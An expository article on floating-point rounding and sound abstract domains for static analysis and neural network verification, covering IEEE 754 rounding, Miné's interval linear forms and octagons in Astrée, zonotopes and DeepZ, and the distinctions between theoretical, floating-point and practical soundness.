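# Abstract domains that stay sound under floating-point rounding, from program analysis to neural network verification

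## Rounding, abstract interpretation and what a verifier claims

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, for example that an image classifier gives the same label to every slightly altered copy of an image. The proof usually treats the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network, however, is a program that computes in floating point, a finite substitute for the real numbers in which most operations round their result. The verifier also computes in floating point. One rounding error is tiny, but a network can perform millions of operations for a single input, and a property that holds for the function on the reals can fail for the deployed program.

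One line of work deals with this inside the *abstract domain*, the family of shapes an analyser uses to describe sets of possible values. It began in program analysis with *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (Miné, 2004), which enclosed the rounding errors of avionics code in linear expressions with interval coefficients. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to neural networks with an analyser named DeepZ. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, whose later successor, GPUPoly, runs on graphics processors. The DeepZ and DeepPoly papers both claim soundness for floating-point arithmetic, but that claim can mean more than one thing.

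### How a 32-bit float rounds

Nearly all processors follow the IEEE 754 standard, which dates from 1985. A number in its 32-bit format has a sign bit s, an 8-bit exponent field E and a 23-bit fraction f. When E is between 1 and 254, the number is called normalised and its value is (-1)^s × 2^(E-127) × 1.f. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 4, so it has sign bit 0, exponent field 129 and a fraction that begins 101 in binary. The largest normalised number is about 3.4 × 10^38. When E is 0, the leading 1 becomes a 0 and the value is (-1)^s × 2^-126 × 0.f. These subnormal, or denormalised, numbers fill the space between zero and the smallest normalised number in even steps of 2^-149. E = 255 encodes the infinities and the error code NaN ("not a number").

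Between 2^k and 2^(k+1), neighbouring floats lie 2^(k-23) apart. Just above 1 the gap is about 10^-7. From 2^24 (16,777,216) onwards it is at least 2, so the format cannot represent odd integers there. When the exact result of an operation falls between two floats, the processor rounds it to one of them, and the standard offers four rounding modes: to nearest, towards zero, towards plus infinity and towards minus infinity. Rounding to nearest is the default, and a tie goes to the neighbour whose last bit is 0. Results beyond the largest float overflow to infinity. Results too small for the normalised range lose relative accuracy and may become zero, which is called underflow.

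Numerical analysts compress all this into one formula. For a basic operation op on two floats x and y whose result does not overflow,

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d) + e, with |d| ≤ u and |e| ≤ a,

where fl(x op y) is the number that the machine returns. The bound u is the *unit roundoff*, the largest relative error of one operation rounded to nearest, barring underflow and overflow. Its value follows from the gaps. A result between 2^k and 2^(k+1) lies within half a gap, 2^(k-24), of some float, so the relative error is at most 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. Among the subnormal numbers the gap stays at 2^-149 however small the result, no relative bound holds, and the absolute term takes over with a = 2^-150. At most one of the two terms is non-zero in any given rounding, as *Adaptive Precision Cholesky with Error Guarantees* (2026) makes explicit in its version of the model.

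Murray (2026) lists the constants for the common formats in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, including u = 2^-11 for 16-bit floats and u = 2^-53 for 64-bit floats. For addition and subtraction, e is always 0, because the sum of two floats is a whole multiple of the smallest subnormal, so a very small sum is itself a float. In the three rounding modes other than round-to-nearest, the result may be the farther of the two neighbouring floats, so both bounds double.

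The formula covers one operation at a time, and a chain of operations can go wrong by far more. Take 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 in 32-bit floats. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 lies midway between the floats 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. The tie goes to 2^24, and the subtraction leaves 0. In the order (2^24 - 2^24) + 1 nothing rounds at all, and the result is 1. So floating-point addition is not associative. Note that the only rounding in the faulty calculation had a relative error just under u, entirely within the model. The subtraction then cancelled everything except that error. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums of this kind to show that order and precision both matter, and the rounding mode matters as well:

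| Arithmetic | Rounding mode | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | none | any | 1 |
| 32-bit floats | to nearest | (2^24 + 1) - 2^24 | 0 |
| 32-bit floats | to nearest | (2^24 - 2^24) + 1 | 1 |
| 32-bit floats | towards plus infinity | (2^24 + 1) - 2^24 | 2 |
| 64-bit floats | to nearest | (2^24 + 1) - 2^24 | 1 |

A neural network consists largely of long sums, which software libraries compute in different ways. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran the first layer of a network on the MNIST test images of handwritten digits, using five PyTorch implementations of that layer, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. The rounding errors usually differed from one implementation to another. They also changed one pixel by at most a millionth and saw the output scores fluctuate irregularly, although no neuron had switched on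 or off. Strictly speaking, a network's output has no definite value until the number format, rounding mode and order of operations are fixed.

### The robustness question

The property that these verifiers mostly try to prove is local robustness. A classifier computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Let x be an image with label t, and let ε be a small number. The network is robust at x if, for every image x' whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, and for every other label j,

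score_t(x') - score_j(x') > 0.

Some work measures the distance between images differently (Murray uses the Euclidean distance), but the question has the same form. Researchers often append one more layer that computes the differences between scores, so that the verifier only has to show that certain outputs stay positive.

Testing cannot cover every permitted input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel make 2^784 images, as Singh and colleagues note in the DeepPoly paper. *Complete* verifiers translate the network into a logical or integer-programming problem and return either a proof or a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete for networks with the usual activation functions, so these verifiers scale badly. In most cases they are also complete only in theory, because their solvers usually compute in floating-point arithmetic.

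An incomplete verifier computes an enclosure, a set that certainly includes every output the network can produce from the region around x, and probably includes many that it cannot. If the required property holds for the whole enclosure, it holds for the network. If the property fails somewhere in the enclosure, the result is inconclusive, because the network may really misclassify some x' or the enclosure may simply be too loose. An enclosure that is too large can prevent a proof, but one that is too small can produce a false proof. The verifier can therefore handle rounding by enlarging the enclosure to cover a bound on each operation's error, without knowing the exact error.

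### Intervals on one neuron

The general theory of such enclosures is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a computer can represent. Each shape stands for a set of possible values of the program's variables, called the shape's *concretisation*. For each operation in the program, the domain supplies an *abstract transformer*, a rule that maps an input shape to an output shape. A transformer is sound if, for every input shape, applying the operation to any values in that shape's concretisation gives a result in the output shape's concretisation. Sound transformers can be chained, so applying them layer by layer gives a sound enclosure of the output.

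Intervals are the simplest domain. An element assigns each variable a lower and an upper bound, and its concretisation is the box of all combinations of values within the bounds. The transformers are ordinary interval arithmetic:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d];
- [a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d, b - c];
- for a product, the smallest and the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.

A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum to an activation function. The most common activation function is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. It maps the interval [a, b] to [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

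The example network in the DeepPoly paper has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1. Its first neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2). Interval arithmetic gives [-2, 2] for the sum and [0, 2] after ReLU, and both ranges are exact. The neighbouring neuron computes ReLU(x1 - x2) and has the same two intervals. A neuron in the next layer adds the two results, and interval analysis bounds the sum by [0, 4].

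The sum never actually exceeds 2. The first neuron reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and the second then returns 0. A box cannot express that link between the two neurons. This loss of precision occurs even in exact arithmetic, and it is why verifiers moved to *relational* domains, such as zonotopes and polyhedra, which record links between variables.

### Two places where rounding enters

The discussion so far has assumed exact arithmetic in both the network and the analyser. Miné's lecture notes, *Non-linear and Floating-Point Abstractions* (2014), separate two problems that arise without that assumption. The first is to analyse a program that computes in floats, so that the enclosure has to cover the program's own rounding. The second is to write an analyser that itself computes in floats. Exact fractions would avoid the second problem, but they are slow, and in the polyhedra domain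 their numerators and denominators can grow very large. The problems are independent, as Miné says, because an analyser with exact fractions can study a float program, and an analyser in floats can study a function on the reals. The hard case is an analyser in floats for programs in floats. Murray makes the same distinction for neural networks, between rounding in the network's execution and rounding in the certifier's own computation.

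For plain intervals, *directed rounding* handles both. It rounds every lower bound towards minus infinity and every upper bound towards plus infinity. In 32-bit floats, it turns the troublesome sum [2^24, 2^24] + [1, 1] into [2^24, 2^24 + 2], and subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2]. This interval contains the real value, 1, and the values the machine returns when it rounds to nearest, 0, and when it rounds upwards, 2.

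This succeeds because rounding is monotonic, meaning that a larger number never rounds to a smaller float. Suppose x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. Then a + c rounded down is at most a + c rounded in whatever mode the program uses, which is at most x + y rounded in that mode. The upper bound follows in the same way. Szász and colleagues repeat this step for each addition in an expression to prove that the interval contains the floating-point result. The interval also contains the real result, by a standard fact of interval arithmetic. Miné had already used monotonicity in 2004 so that his analyser did not need to know the program's rounding mode, which a program can change while it runs.

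He also warned that the analyser may use a coarser format than the program, since outward rounding to a coarser grid only widens the interval, but that a finer format is unsound. For example, if the analyser computes the sum in 64-bit floats, both bounds are exactly 1, and the interval [1, 1] misses the 0 that a 32-bit program returns. This mattered in 2004 because Intel's x86 processors held intermediate results in 80-bit registers and rounded them to the declared format only when storing them in memory, so an analyst could not tell from the source code how precise each step would be.

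The argument from monotonicity follows the program operation by operation, whereas relational domains collect terms, cancel them and combine constraints, which requires associativity and distributivity. A typical step derives X - Z ≤ c + d from X - Y ≤ c and Y - Z ≤ d. Let X = 1, Y = -2^24 and Z = 0, with 32-bit subtraction rounded to nearest. The machine computes 2^24 for X - Y and -2^24 for Y - Z, so the derived bound on X - Z is 0, but the machine computes 1 for X - Z. Directed rounding of c + d does not help, because that sum is exact and the error comes from the program's own subtraction, X - Y. Miné replaced each floating-point expression with an interval linear form over the real numbers, where the algebra is valid again.

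### Three notions of soundness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Three versions of this definition are in use. They differ in what the property must be true of, and therefore in which outputs the computed bounds must contain.

*Theoretical soundness* requires the verifier's bounds to contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. This definition covers the verifier's rounding errors but not the network's. For example, the bounds for the sum 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 must contain 1.

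*Floating-point soundness* requires the bounds to contain the network's output when it is run in floating point with a stated format, rounding mode and order of operations. With 32-bit floats, rounding to nearest and addition from left to right, the bounds on this sum must contain 0. Neither notion implies the other. The interval [1, 1] is sound only in the theoretical sense, and [0, 0] only in the floating-point sense.

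Jia and Rinard tried to construct cases where this difference matters for real networks, whose errors are of the order of 10^-7. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, only just declared it robust. Then they took the permitted variant of the image that came closest to a different label, and randomly shifted its pixels by up to 2 × 10^-7 until the PyTorch network misclassified it. This worked for several implementations, though each needed its own search because each rounds differently. However, MIPVerify uses a solver that works in 64-bit floats, so the network's rounding may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

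Murray attacked a certifier that computes in exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof. The certifier is cautious because it uses an upper bound on how fast the scores can change as the input moves, but this caution does not absorb the network's rounding. For each of three 32-bit image classifiers, he collected 30 pairs of inputs in which one input is certified as robust but the network labels the other differently. The inputs in each pair were only about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 apart. A search starting from ordinary test images found no such pairs at the distances for which people actually certify these networks.

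Then he let the attacker choose the weights. He added 10^6 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer, which is the 2^24 trick on a larger scale. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search now found an ordinary image within the certified distance that the network labeled differently. The search is incomplete, so 24 is a lower bound.

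So for networks trained in good faith, a proof about the reals may well be good enough in practice, at least on models like these three. But a verifier that analyzes only the real-valued function cannot distinguish these networks from doctored ones.

Szász and colleagues use the term *practical soundness* for bounds that contain every output the deployed network can produce in its actual environment, meaning the number format, hardware, software optimisations, order of operations and any randomness in these. Because a graphics processor that adds terms in whatever order its parallel threads finish may return different outputs for the same input, they treat the deployed network as a function from an input to a *set* of possible outputs. Robustness has to hold for every member of the set. If the library may add the sum in either order, the bounds must contain both 0 and 1. The interval [0,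 2] from the left-to-right analysis contains both. An analyser that started with 2^24 - 2^24 would report [1, 1], which is floating-point sound for that order but excludes the 0 produced by the other.

Singh and colleagues describe DeepZ and DeepPoly as sound for floating-point arithmetic, which most naturally suggests that the bounds cover the network as it runs in floating point. Szász and colleagues say both tools are only theoretically sound, and argue that no verifier they know of is practically sound. Floating-point soundness and practical soundness are the same when the environment is deterministic and the verifier exactly reproduces its number format, rounding mode and order of operations.

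## 2004: interval linear forms for avionics code

Miné devised his interval linear forms for Astrée, an analyser that he and colleagues in Paris were building for flight-control software. Astrée examines a C program without running it and tries to prove that no execution can overflow, divide by zero or perform an invalid operation. The programs have 100,000 lines or more, and an engineer has to investigate every alarm, so false alarms must be rare. The proof does not have to show that the results are accurate, so rounding and underflow are acceptable, but the computed ranges must include their effects or the analysis could miss an overflow.

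A first prototype used plain intervals, which are sound for floats but turned out to be too coarse. Miné's example is a rate limiter, a loop in which an output Y follows an input X but may change only by a limited amount at each step. Y starts at 0. Every pass of the loop reads a new X between -128 and 128 and a new limit D between 0 and 16, and then runs five statements:

1. S = Y
2. R = X - S
3. Y = X
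4. if R ≤ -D, then Y = S - D
5. if R ≥ D, then Y = S + D

The new Y always lies between the old Y and X, so with real numbers it never leaves [-128, 128]. Interval analysis cannot prove this because it keeps separate ranges for R, X and S and does not record that R is the difference of X and S. The tests in statements 4 and 5 therefore give no information about S. In this analysis, Y can drift by 16 on every pass, so its range after n passes is [-128 - 16n, 128 + 16n]. No finite range holds for every n, so the analyser must report a possible overflow in code that is safe.

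### Translating float expressions into real ones

A relational domain could keep the link between R, X and S, but its algorithms rely on algebra that rounding invalidates. Even X + (Y - X) usually differs from Y in floating-point arithmetic.

Miné interpreted every constraint over the real numbers. A float is a real number, so X - Y ≤ c can refer to the exact difference between the values stored in X and Y, even if the program never computes that difference. The usual algebra holds for such constraints, but the analysis must still translate each assignment and test in the program into real arithmetic. An exact translation would have to include the rounding function, which is highly non-linear, so Miné used an enclosure instead.

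The enclosure is an interval linear form,

i0 + i1·v1 + ... + in·vn,

where v1 to vn are the program's variables and i0 to in are intervals. For given values of the variables it yields an interval. For example, [0.9, 1.1]X + [-1, 1] yields [0.8, 3.2] when X = 2. Two forms add or subtract coefficient by coefficient, and multiplying or dividing a form by an interval means doing so to each coefficient.

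Rounding then needs a bound that fits this format. Let p be the number of fraction bits and m the smallest positive float, so that p = 23 and m = 2^-149 for 32-bit floats. Writing ⊕ for the machine's addition, and similarly ⊖, ⊗ and ⊘ for its other operations, Miné uses

|(x ⊕ y) - (x + y)| ≤ 2^-p (|x| + |y|) + m.

The first term covers normalised results and the second subnormal ones. The factor 2^-p is twice the unit roundoff u because the bound must hold in all four rounding modes. Miné's doctoral thesis, *Domaines numériques abstraits faiblement relationnels* (2004), notes that an analyser can halve both terms for a program known to round to nearest.

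The bound contains |x| + |y|, although |x + y| would be tighter, because it lets each operand contribute its own error separately. Given a form l, its error form ε(l) replaces every coefficient [a, b] by max(|a|, |b|) × [-2^-p, 2^-p]. The translation, which Miné calls linearisation, then works from the innermost sub-expressions outwards. A variable V becomes [1, 1]V, and a constant becomes the interval between its two roundings, down and up. If e1 and e2 are expressions with forms l1 and l2, the rules for the four operations are:

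- e1 ⊕ e2 becomes l1 + l2 + ε(l1) + ε(l2) + m[-1, 1];
- e1 ⊖ e2 becomes l1 - l2 + ε(l1) + ε(l2) + m[-1, 1];
- [a, b] ⊗ e2 becomes [a, b]·l2 + [a, b]·ε(l2) + m[-1, 1];
- e1 ⊘ [a, b] becomes l1/[a, b] + ε(l1)/[a, b] + m[-1, 1], provided that [a, b] does not contain 0.

These rules give slightly wider bounds than necessary. The term m is unnecessary for addition and subtraction, where a subnormal result is always exact. The error terms also remain when the operands cancel. For example, the machine computes X ⊖ X as exactly 0, but the rule gives [-2^-22, 2^-22]X + m[-1, 1].

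Analyzing a neuron with fixed weights, up to its activation function, requires only the rules for addition and for multiplication by a constant. In a left-to-right sum of 784 products, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, the first weight goes through one multiplication and 783 additions, so its coefficient widens by a relative amount of about 784 × 2^-23, or roughly 10^-4, in either direction.

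Control software also multiplies variables by each other, and a product of two variables has no linear form. Miné handles this with *intervalisation*, which replaces every variable in one factor with its known range, evaluates that factor to a single interval, and then applies the rule for [a, b] ⊗ e2. It also reduces any divisor that contains variables to an interval. For a product, the analyser has to choose which factor to reduce, and the choice affects precision. If T lies in [-1, 1] and Y is at least 0, reducing T turns X = T × Y into X = [-1, 1]Y, from which a relational domain can conclude that |X| ≤ Y. It could not conclude this if the analyser reduced Y instead.

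Miné's thesis compares several strategies for this choice. One of its test cases is the interpolation X × Y - X × Z + Z, with X in [0, 1], Y in [0, 10] and Z in [0, 20]. Flattening X gives [0, 1]Y + [0, 1]Z, which proves that the result is never negative. Flattening Y and Z instead gives [-20, 10]X + Z, which allows results down to -20. Astrée uses a simpler rule by team member Jérôme Feret, which flattens the factor whose range is narrower relative to the magnitude of its values. A factor that is constant apart from rounding error therefore counts as narrow even if its value is large.

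### What the theorem fixes and what it leaves open

Miné states in Theorem 1 of his 2004 paper that linearisation loses no possible result if plain interval arithmetic finds no possible run-time error in the expression, the linearisation succeeds, and every variable's value lies in its known range. Evaluating the linear form in real arithmetic on the same values then gives an interval that contains the value the machine computes for the expression.

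The proof is by induction over the operations. For an addition, let x and y be the machine's values for e1 and e2, and suppose that l1 and l2 contain them. The exact sum x + y then lies in l1 + l2, and the machine's result differs from it by at most 2^-p (|x| + |y|) + m. Since x is a sum of coefficients from l1 times the values of the variables, |x| is at most the sum of each variable's absolute value times the largest absolute value of its coefficient. Multiplied by 2^-p, that sum is the half-width of ε(l1) for the same values of the variables. The same holds for y and ε(l2), so the three error terms in the rule cover the rounding error. The argument for the other operations is similar.

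The induction follows one fixed expression tree, and the error terms depend on its shape. Let A = B = C = 1 and D = 2^24, in 32-bit floats rounded to nearest. In ((A ⊕ B) ⊕ C) ⊕ D, the variable D is in only one addition and contributes an error of 2^-23 × 2^24 = 2, while the small variables contribute only about 10^-6. The form gives an interval of slightly more than 2 on either side of the exact sum, 2^24 + 3. The machine returns 2^24 + 4, which is inside this interval. If a compiler rearranged the sum as ((D ⊕ A) ⊕ B) ⊕ C, each 1 would fall midway between two floats and be rounded away, so the machine would return 2^24, which is outside the interval. The theorem still holds because it covers only the first expression. The second has its own form, in which D is in three additions and contributes an error of about 6.

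The interval linear forms do not depend on the rounding mode. They also remain valid if the processor computes some intermediate results in a finer format than the source code declares, as Intel's 80-bit registers did. The processor then rounds a 64-bit sum twice, which can give a different float from rounding once, but the worst-case error terms cover the difference. The analysis therefore needs only the lowest precision at which each operation runs, which the declared types normally provide.

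Unlike in plain interval analysis, the analyser can use any number format for its own calculations, because a linear form already includes the program's rounding in its error terms. The analyser only has to enclose interval arithmetic over the reals, which outward rounding does in any format. A finer format only tightens the coefficients. The analyser may also add the terms in any order when it flattens a form to an interval.

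If the analyser's own arithmetic overflows during linearisation, the linearisation fails and the analyser uses plain intervals for that expression instead. Such a failure does not mean that the program has an error. The analyser also uses plain intervals to check for run-time errors. If it cannot rule out an overflow or a division by zero, it reports an alarm and continues with the full range of floats as the assigned variable's value.

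### The example Z = X - 0.25X

Miné illustrates the rules with the assignment Z = X ⊖ (0.25 ⊗ X) in 32-bit floats. Here δ is 2^-23 and, as before, m is 2^-149.

1. The constant 0.25 is a float, so it becomes [0.25, 0.25]. The rule for multiplication turns 0.25 ⊗ X into [0.25 - 0.25δ, 0.25 + 0.25δ]X + m[-1, 1].
2. Subtracting this form from X leaves [0.75 - 0.25δ, 0.75 + 0.25δ]X + m[-1, 1].
3. The rounding of the subtraction adds the error form of X, which is [-δ, δ]X. It also adds the error form of the product, which is 0.25(δ + δ²)[-1, 1]X + δm[-1, 1], and a further m[-1, 1].
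4. In total, the coefficient of X is 0.75 ± (1.5δ + 0.25δ²), which runs from about 0.7499998 to 0.7500002. The constant is (2 + δ)m[-1, 1].

The absolute term is therefore about 2^-148, or 2.8 × 10^-45. Miné's paper gives the same coefficient but prints 2.35 × 10^-38 for the absolute term. That is 2 × 2^-126, twice the smallest *normalised* float, whereas the paper defines the underflow term by the smallest positive float. The thesis follows that definition, explicitly using 2^-149 in its analysis of the rate limiter. Miné's lecture notes also give 2^-149 as the absolute error, but repeat 2.35 × 10^-38 two slides later. The printed figure is almost certainly a slip. It doesn't affect soundness, because it only widens the enclosure. It makes the absolute term about eight million times larger, but the term is negligible either way.

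The linear form is more precise because it collects the two occurrences of X into one coefficient before evaluation. If X ranges over [-1, 1], the form bounds |Z| by just over 0.75, while plain intervals treat the two occurrences as unrelated and give a bound of 1.25. Linearisation can therefore sharpen even a non-relational analysis.

This simplification fails if the programmer writes Y = 0.25X and then Z = X - Y, because X appears only once in the second assignment. Miné's analyser therefore stores the form last assigned to each variable and substitutes it into later expressions. When the program changes a variable, the analyser must discard any stored form that contains it. Where two branches meet, it keeps a variable's form only if that form is the same on both branches. The thesis develops this into a separate technique, *symbolic constant propagation*, which stores whole expressions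 rather than linear forms.

Linearisation can also give a wider range than plain intervals. If two variables each lie in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds their machine sum by exactly [0, 2], since both ends are floats. The linear form gives a range from just below 0 to just above 2 + 2^-22, because it allows for a rounding error even at the ends of the range. Astrée computes both ranges and takes their intersection.

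### Octagons

The first relational domain Miné adapted was his own *octagon* domain, which stores constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c for every pair of variables. In two dimensions, these constraints define a shape with at most eight sides. Octagons express less than general polyhedra but require far less computation. The main algorithm, called closure, combines constraints to tighten others. For example, it combines x - y ≤ c and y + z ≤ d to get x + z ≤ c + d. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables.

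The octagon domain is easy to implement in floats. It stores only upper bounds, and its algorithms only add, compare and sometimes halve them, so rounding every result towards plus infinity is sound. A bound that overflows becomes plus infinity, which imposes no constraint. Rounding loses some precision because closure no longer finds the tightest possible bounds. As a result, the test for whether one octagon contains another may miss a true inclusion, but it never confirms a false one. Miné reports in the thesis that the team had not yet found a false alarm in Astrée that exact arithmetic in the octagons would have removed.

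Linear forms enter when the program assigns a new value to a variable. For X = Y ⊕ Z with Y and Z in [0, 1], the form is

X = [1 - 2^-23, 1 + 2^-23](Y + Z) + m[-1, 1].

To bound X - Y, the analyser subtracts Y from the form before it inserts any ranges. Y then has the coefficient [-2^-23, 2^-23], so its term adds at most 2^-23, and the rest is at most 1 + 2^-23 + m. This gives X - Y ≤ 1 + 2^-22 + m, whereas exact arithmetic would give X - Y ≤ 1. Repeating this for every other variable takes time proportional to the number of variables. An exact assignment would require polyhedra, which take much more computation.

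Tests work the same way. If the program continues only when Y ⊕ Z ≤ 1, the analyser can conclude that Y + Z ≤ 1 + 2^-22 + m, but not that Y + Z ≤ 1, because the machine could have rounded a slightly larger sum down to 1.

For the rate limiter, the paper reports that octagons bound Y by [-136, 136] however often the loop runs, while the optimal bound is [-128, 128]. It gives no derivation. The thesis derives a bound of 144 on |Y| in real arithmetic and about 144.00005 in 32-bit floats, and the lecture notes also give the latter figure. Leaving out rounding, the thesis derives its bound as follows. An octagon cannot store R = X - S, which involves three variables, but it can store the consequence that R + S lies in [-128, 128]. When R ≤ -D, R cannot be positive, so S is at least -128. Then Y = S - D is at least -128 - 16 = -144, and the upper bound follows by symmetry.

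However, closure can derive a tighter bound from the same constraints. R + S ≥ -128 and R + D ≤ 0 together imply S - D ≥ -128. Since Y - S = -D is at least -16, adding the two gives Y - D ≥ -144. The assignment also gives Y + D = S ≥ -128. Adding the last two bounds gives 2Y ≥ -272, so Y ≥ -136. The paper's rules are therefore enough to derive its figure, apart from a rounding allowance of less than 0.0001. The thesis gives a looser bound, but either bound proves that Y cannot overflow.

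The form for Z in the earlier example shows why it is harder to give polyhedra expressions they can use. Polyhedra can store constraints on any number of variables, but their standard algorithms accept only linear expressions in which each coefficient is a single number, though the constant may be an interval. Rounding turns nearly every coefficient into an interval, even if the program contains no intervals. Miné proposed replacing each term [a, b]V by its midpoint, (a + b)/2 × V, and adding to the constant the interval [-(b - a)/2, (b - a)/2] times the range of V. For X in [-1, 1], the term [0.7499998, 0.7500002]X becomes 0.75X plus a constant of about 1.8 × 10^-7 × [-1, 1].

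This conversion is sound but turns relative errors into absolute ones. At X = 0, the original form limits Z to a few multiples of 10^-45, while the converted form allows errors of 10^-7. The converted form also doesn't record which part of the error came from which variable. Miné notes in the thesis that octagons can therefore be more precise than polyhedra, although polyhedra can express more. When the 2004 paper appeared, the conversion was untested, and Miné knew of no polyhedra domain that itself computed soundly in floats. The paper also contrasts linear forms with Éric Goubault's 2001 approach, in which every operation introduces a new variable for its own error.

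### Finding bounds for loops

Because the analyser cannot follow a loop through millions of passes, it looks for ranges that one more pass leaves unchanged. When a bound keeps growing, the analyser moves it to the next value on a fixed list of thresholds, a step called widening. Once the ranges are stable, the analyser makes a few more passes to try to tighten them.

Rounding in the analyser interferes with this search. Near the smallest stable range, a tiny change in the input can make the computed result grow or shrink unpredictably. Miné calls this a chaotic region. To get past it, the analyser enlarges each unstable bound by a small fraction of the largest bound in the octagon. Miné tested several fractions on one program. Without any enlargement, the widening phase took 86 iterations, and the final ranges failed the check that one more pass stays inside them. At a fraction of 0.01, it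 took 46 iterations and the ranges passed. Ranges that fail this check are still sound by construction, but passing it ensures they are safe even if the search procedure has a bug, which is useful in a tool for flight software. None of the fractions he tried, up to 2, produced a false alarm.

### The avionics test

Miné's 2004 experiment analysed one real program, 132,000 lines of C with about 10,000 global variables, half of them 32-bit floats. Most of the program was one large loop that runs 3.6 million times. An octagon over all the variables would have required far too much computation, so the analyser grouped related variables into about 2,400 octagons of 2 to 42 variables each. Some configurations also included Feret's domains for digital filters, which are recursive calculations in which each output depends on earlier ones. These domains also work over real numbers and take their expressions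 from the linearisation.

| Added to plain intervals | Time (s) | Iterations of the main loop | Memory (MB) | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,623 | 150 | 115 | 922 |
| linearisation | 4,001 | 176 | 119 | 825 |
| linearisation and octagons | 3,227 | 69 | 175 | 639 |
| linearisation and filters | 8,939 | 211 | 207 | 363 |
| linearisation, octagons and filters | 4,541 | 72 | 263 | 6 |

On its own, linearisation removed only 97 of the 922 alarms and made the analysis take about two and a half times as long. It was mainly useful because it gave the other domains expressions they could use soundly, and together they reduced the number of alarms to 6. Miné found that changing three lines of code would remove those six as well, without changing the program's behaviour.

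Adding domains slowed each iteration, from about 11 seconds with plain intervals to about 63 seconds with everything switched on. But octagons cut the number of iterations by more than half, presumably because tighter relations let the bounds settle earlier. In total, the full configuration took only 13% longer than linearisation alone, and about half as long as linearisation with filters.

The thesis reports further runs on six programs from the same family, on a different computer. Here Miné started from the full analyser and switched off one component at a time. The two smallest programs had the same number of alarms in every configuration. The other four gave these counts:

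| Lines of C | Alarms without octagons | Alarms with plain intervals | Alarms with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 58 | 391 | 0 |
| 70,000 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 226,000 | 165 | 141 | 1 |
| 400,000 | 804 | 282 | 0 |

"Plain intervals" means that the interval domain used neither linearisation nor symbolic constant propagation, while all other domains stayed on. On at least three of the four programs, removing both reduced precision far more than one would expect from the 97 alarms in the earlier test. On the largest program, it also increased the analysis time from 13 hours 52 minutes to 22 hours 9 minutes, because the analysis needed 172 iterations instead of 96. These runs removed the two techniques together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

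By the end of 2004, Miné could report that Astrée had shown the Airbus A340's main fly-by-wire program, about 100,000 lines long, to be free of run-time errors in less than an hour on a desktop computer. In November, it did the same for an early version of the A380 software. These are strong results for a method that assumes the worst case for every rounding error, though the team had tuned the analyser to this one family of programs. Checking for overflow also requires little precision, since overflow occurs near 3.4 × 10^38. For a variable that stays around 144, an extra 0.00005 makes no difference.

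## 2001 to 2018: zonotopes, from numerical programs to DeepZ

A variable that cannot overflow may still hold an inaccurate value. In 2001, Éric Goubault addressed this with an analysis that bounds the difference between a program's floating-point result and the result of the same operations on real numbers, and splits that difference into contributions from individual operations. With Matthieu Martel and Sylvie Putot, he built it into an analyser called Fluctuat, which at first used intervals. Goubault and Putot then moved to zonotopes, which DeepZ later used for neural networks.

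### Affine forms and shared noise symbols

Zonotopes come from *affine arithmetic*, which João Comba and Jorge Stolfi described in 1993 for computer graphics. It represents a variable x by an *affine form*,

x = a0 + a1·ε1 + ... + an·εn,

where a0 to an are numbers and each *noise symbol* εi stands for an unknown value between -1 and 1. The range of the form is centred on a0 and extends |a1| + ... + |an| to either side. An input known only to lie in [a, b] becomes (a + b)/2 + (b - a)/2·ε, with a new symbol. Two forms add coefficient by coefficient, and multiplying a form by a constant multiplies every coefficient. Neither operation loses any precision.

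In *Static Analysis of Numerical Algorithms*, Goubault and Putot (2006) consider the expression ((x + y) - y) - x, with x and y each in [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for x + y, [-2, 4] after subtracting y, and [-4, 4] after subtracting x. In affine arithmetic, x is 1 + ε1 and y is 1 + ε2. Their sum is 2 + ε1 + ε2, subtracting y leaves 1 + ε1, and subtracting x leaves exactly 0. The terms cancel because both occurrences of a variable share the same symbol, whereas interval arithmetic treats them as independent.

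A *zonotope* is the set of all combinations of values that several affine forms can take together. In the small network from the DeepPoly paper, the inputs are x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, and before ReLU the first two neurons compute ε1 + ε2 and ε1 - ε2. Intervals allow every point in a square of area 16. The zonotope is the exact set of possible pairs, a diamond inside that square with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) and an area of 8.

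This diamond follows from the shared symbols, without any explicit constraint in the representation. *Perturbed Affine Arithmetic for Invariant Computation in Numerical Program Analysis* (Goubault and Putot, 2008) points out that such implicit dependencies make the domain much more efficient than octagons or polyhedra. Adding two forms with n symbols takes n operations, however many variables the program has.

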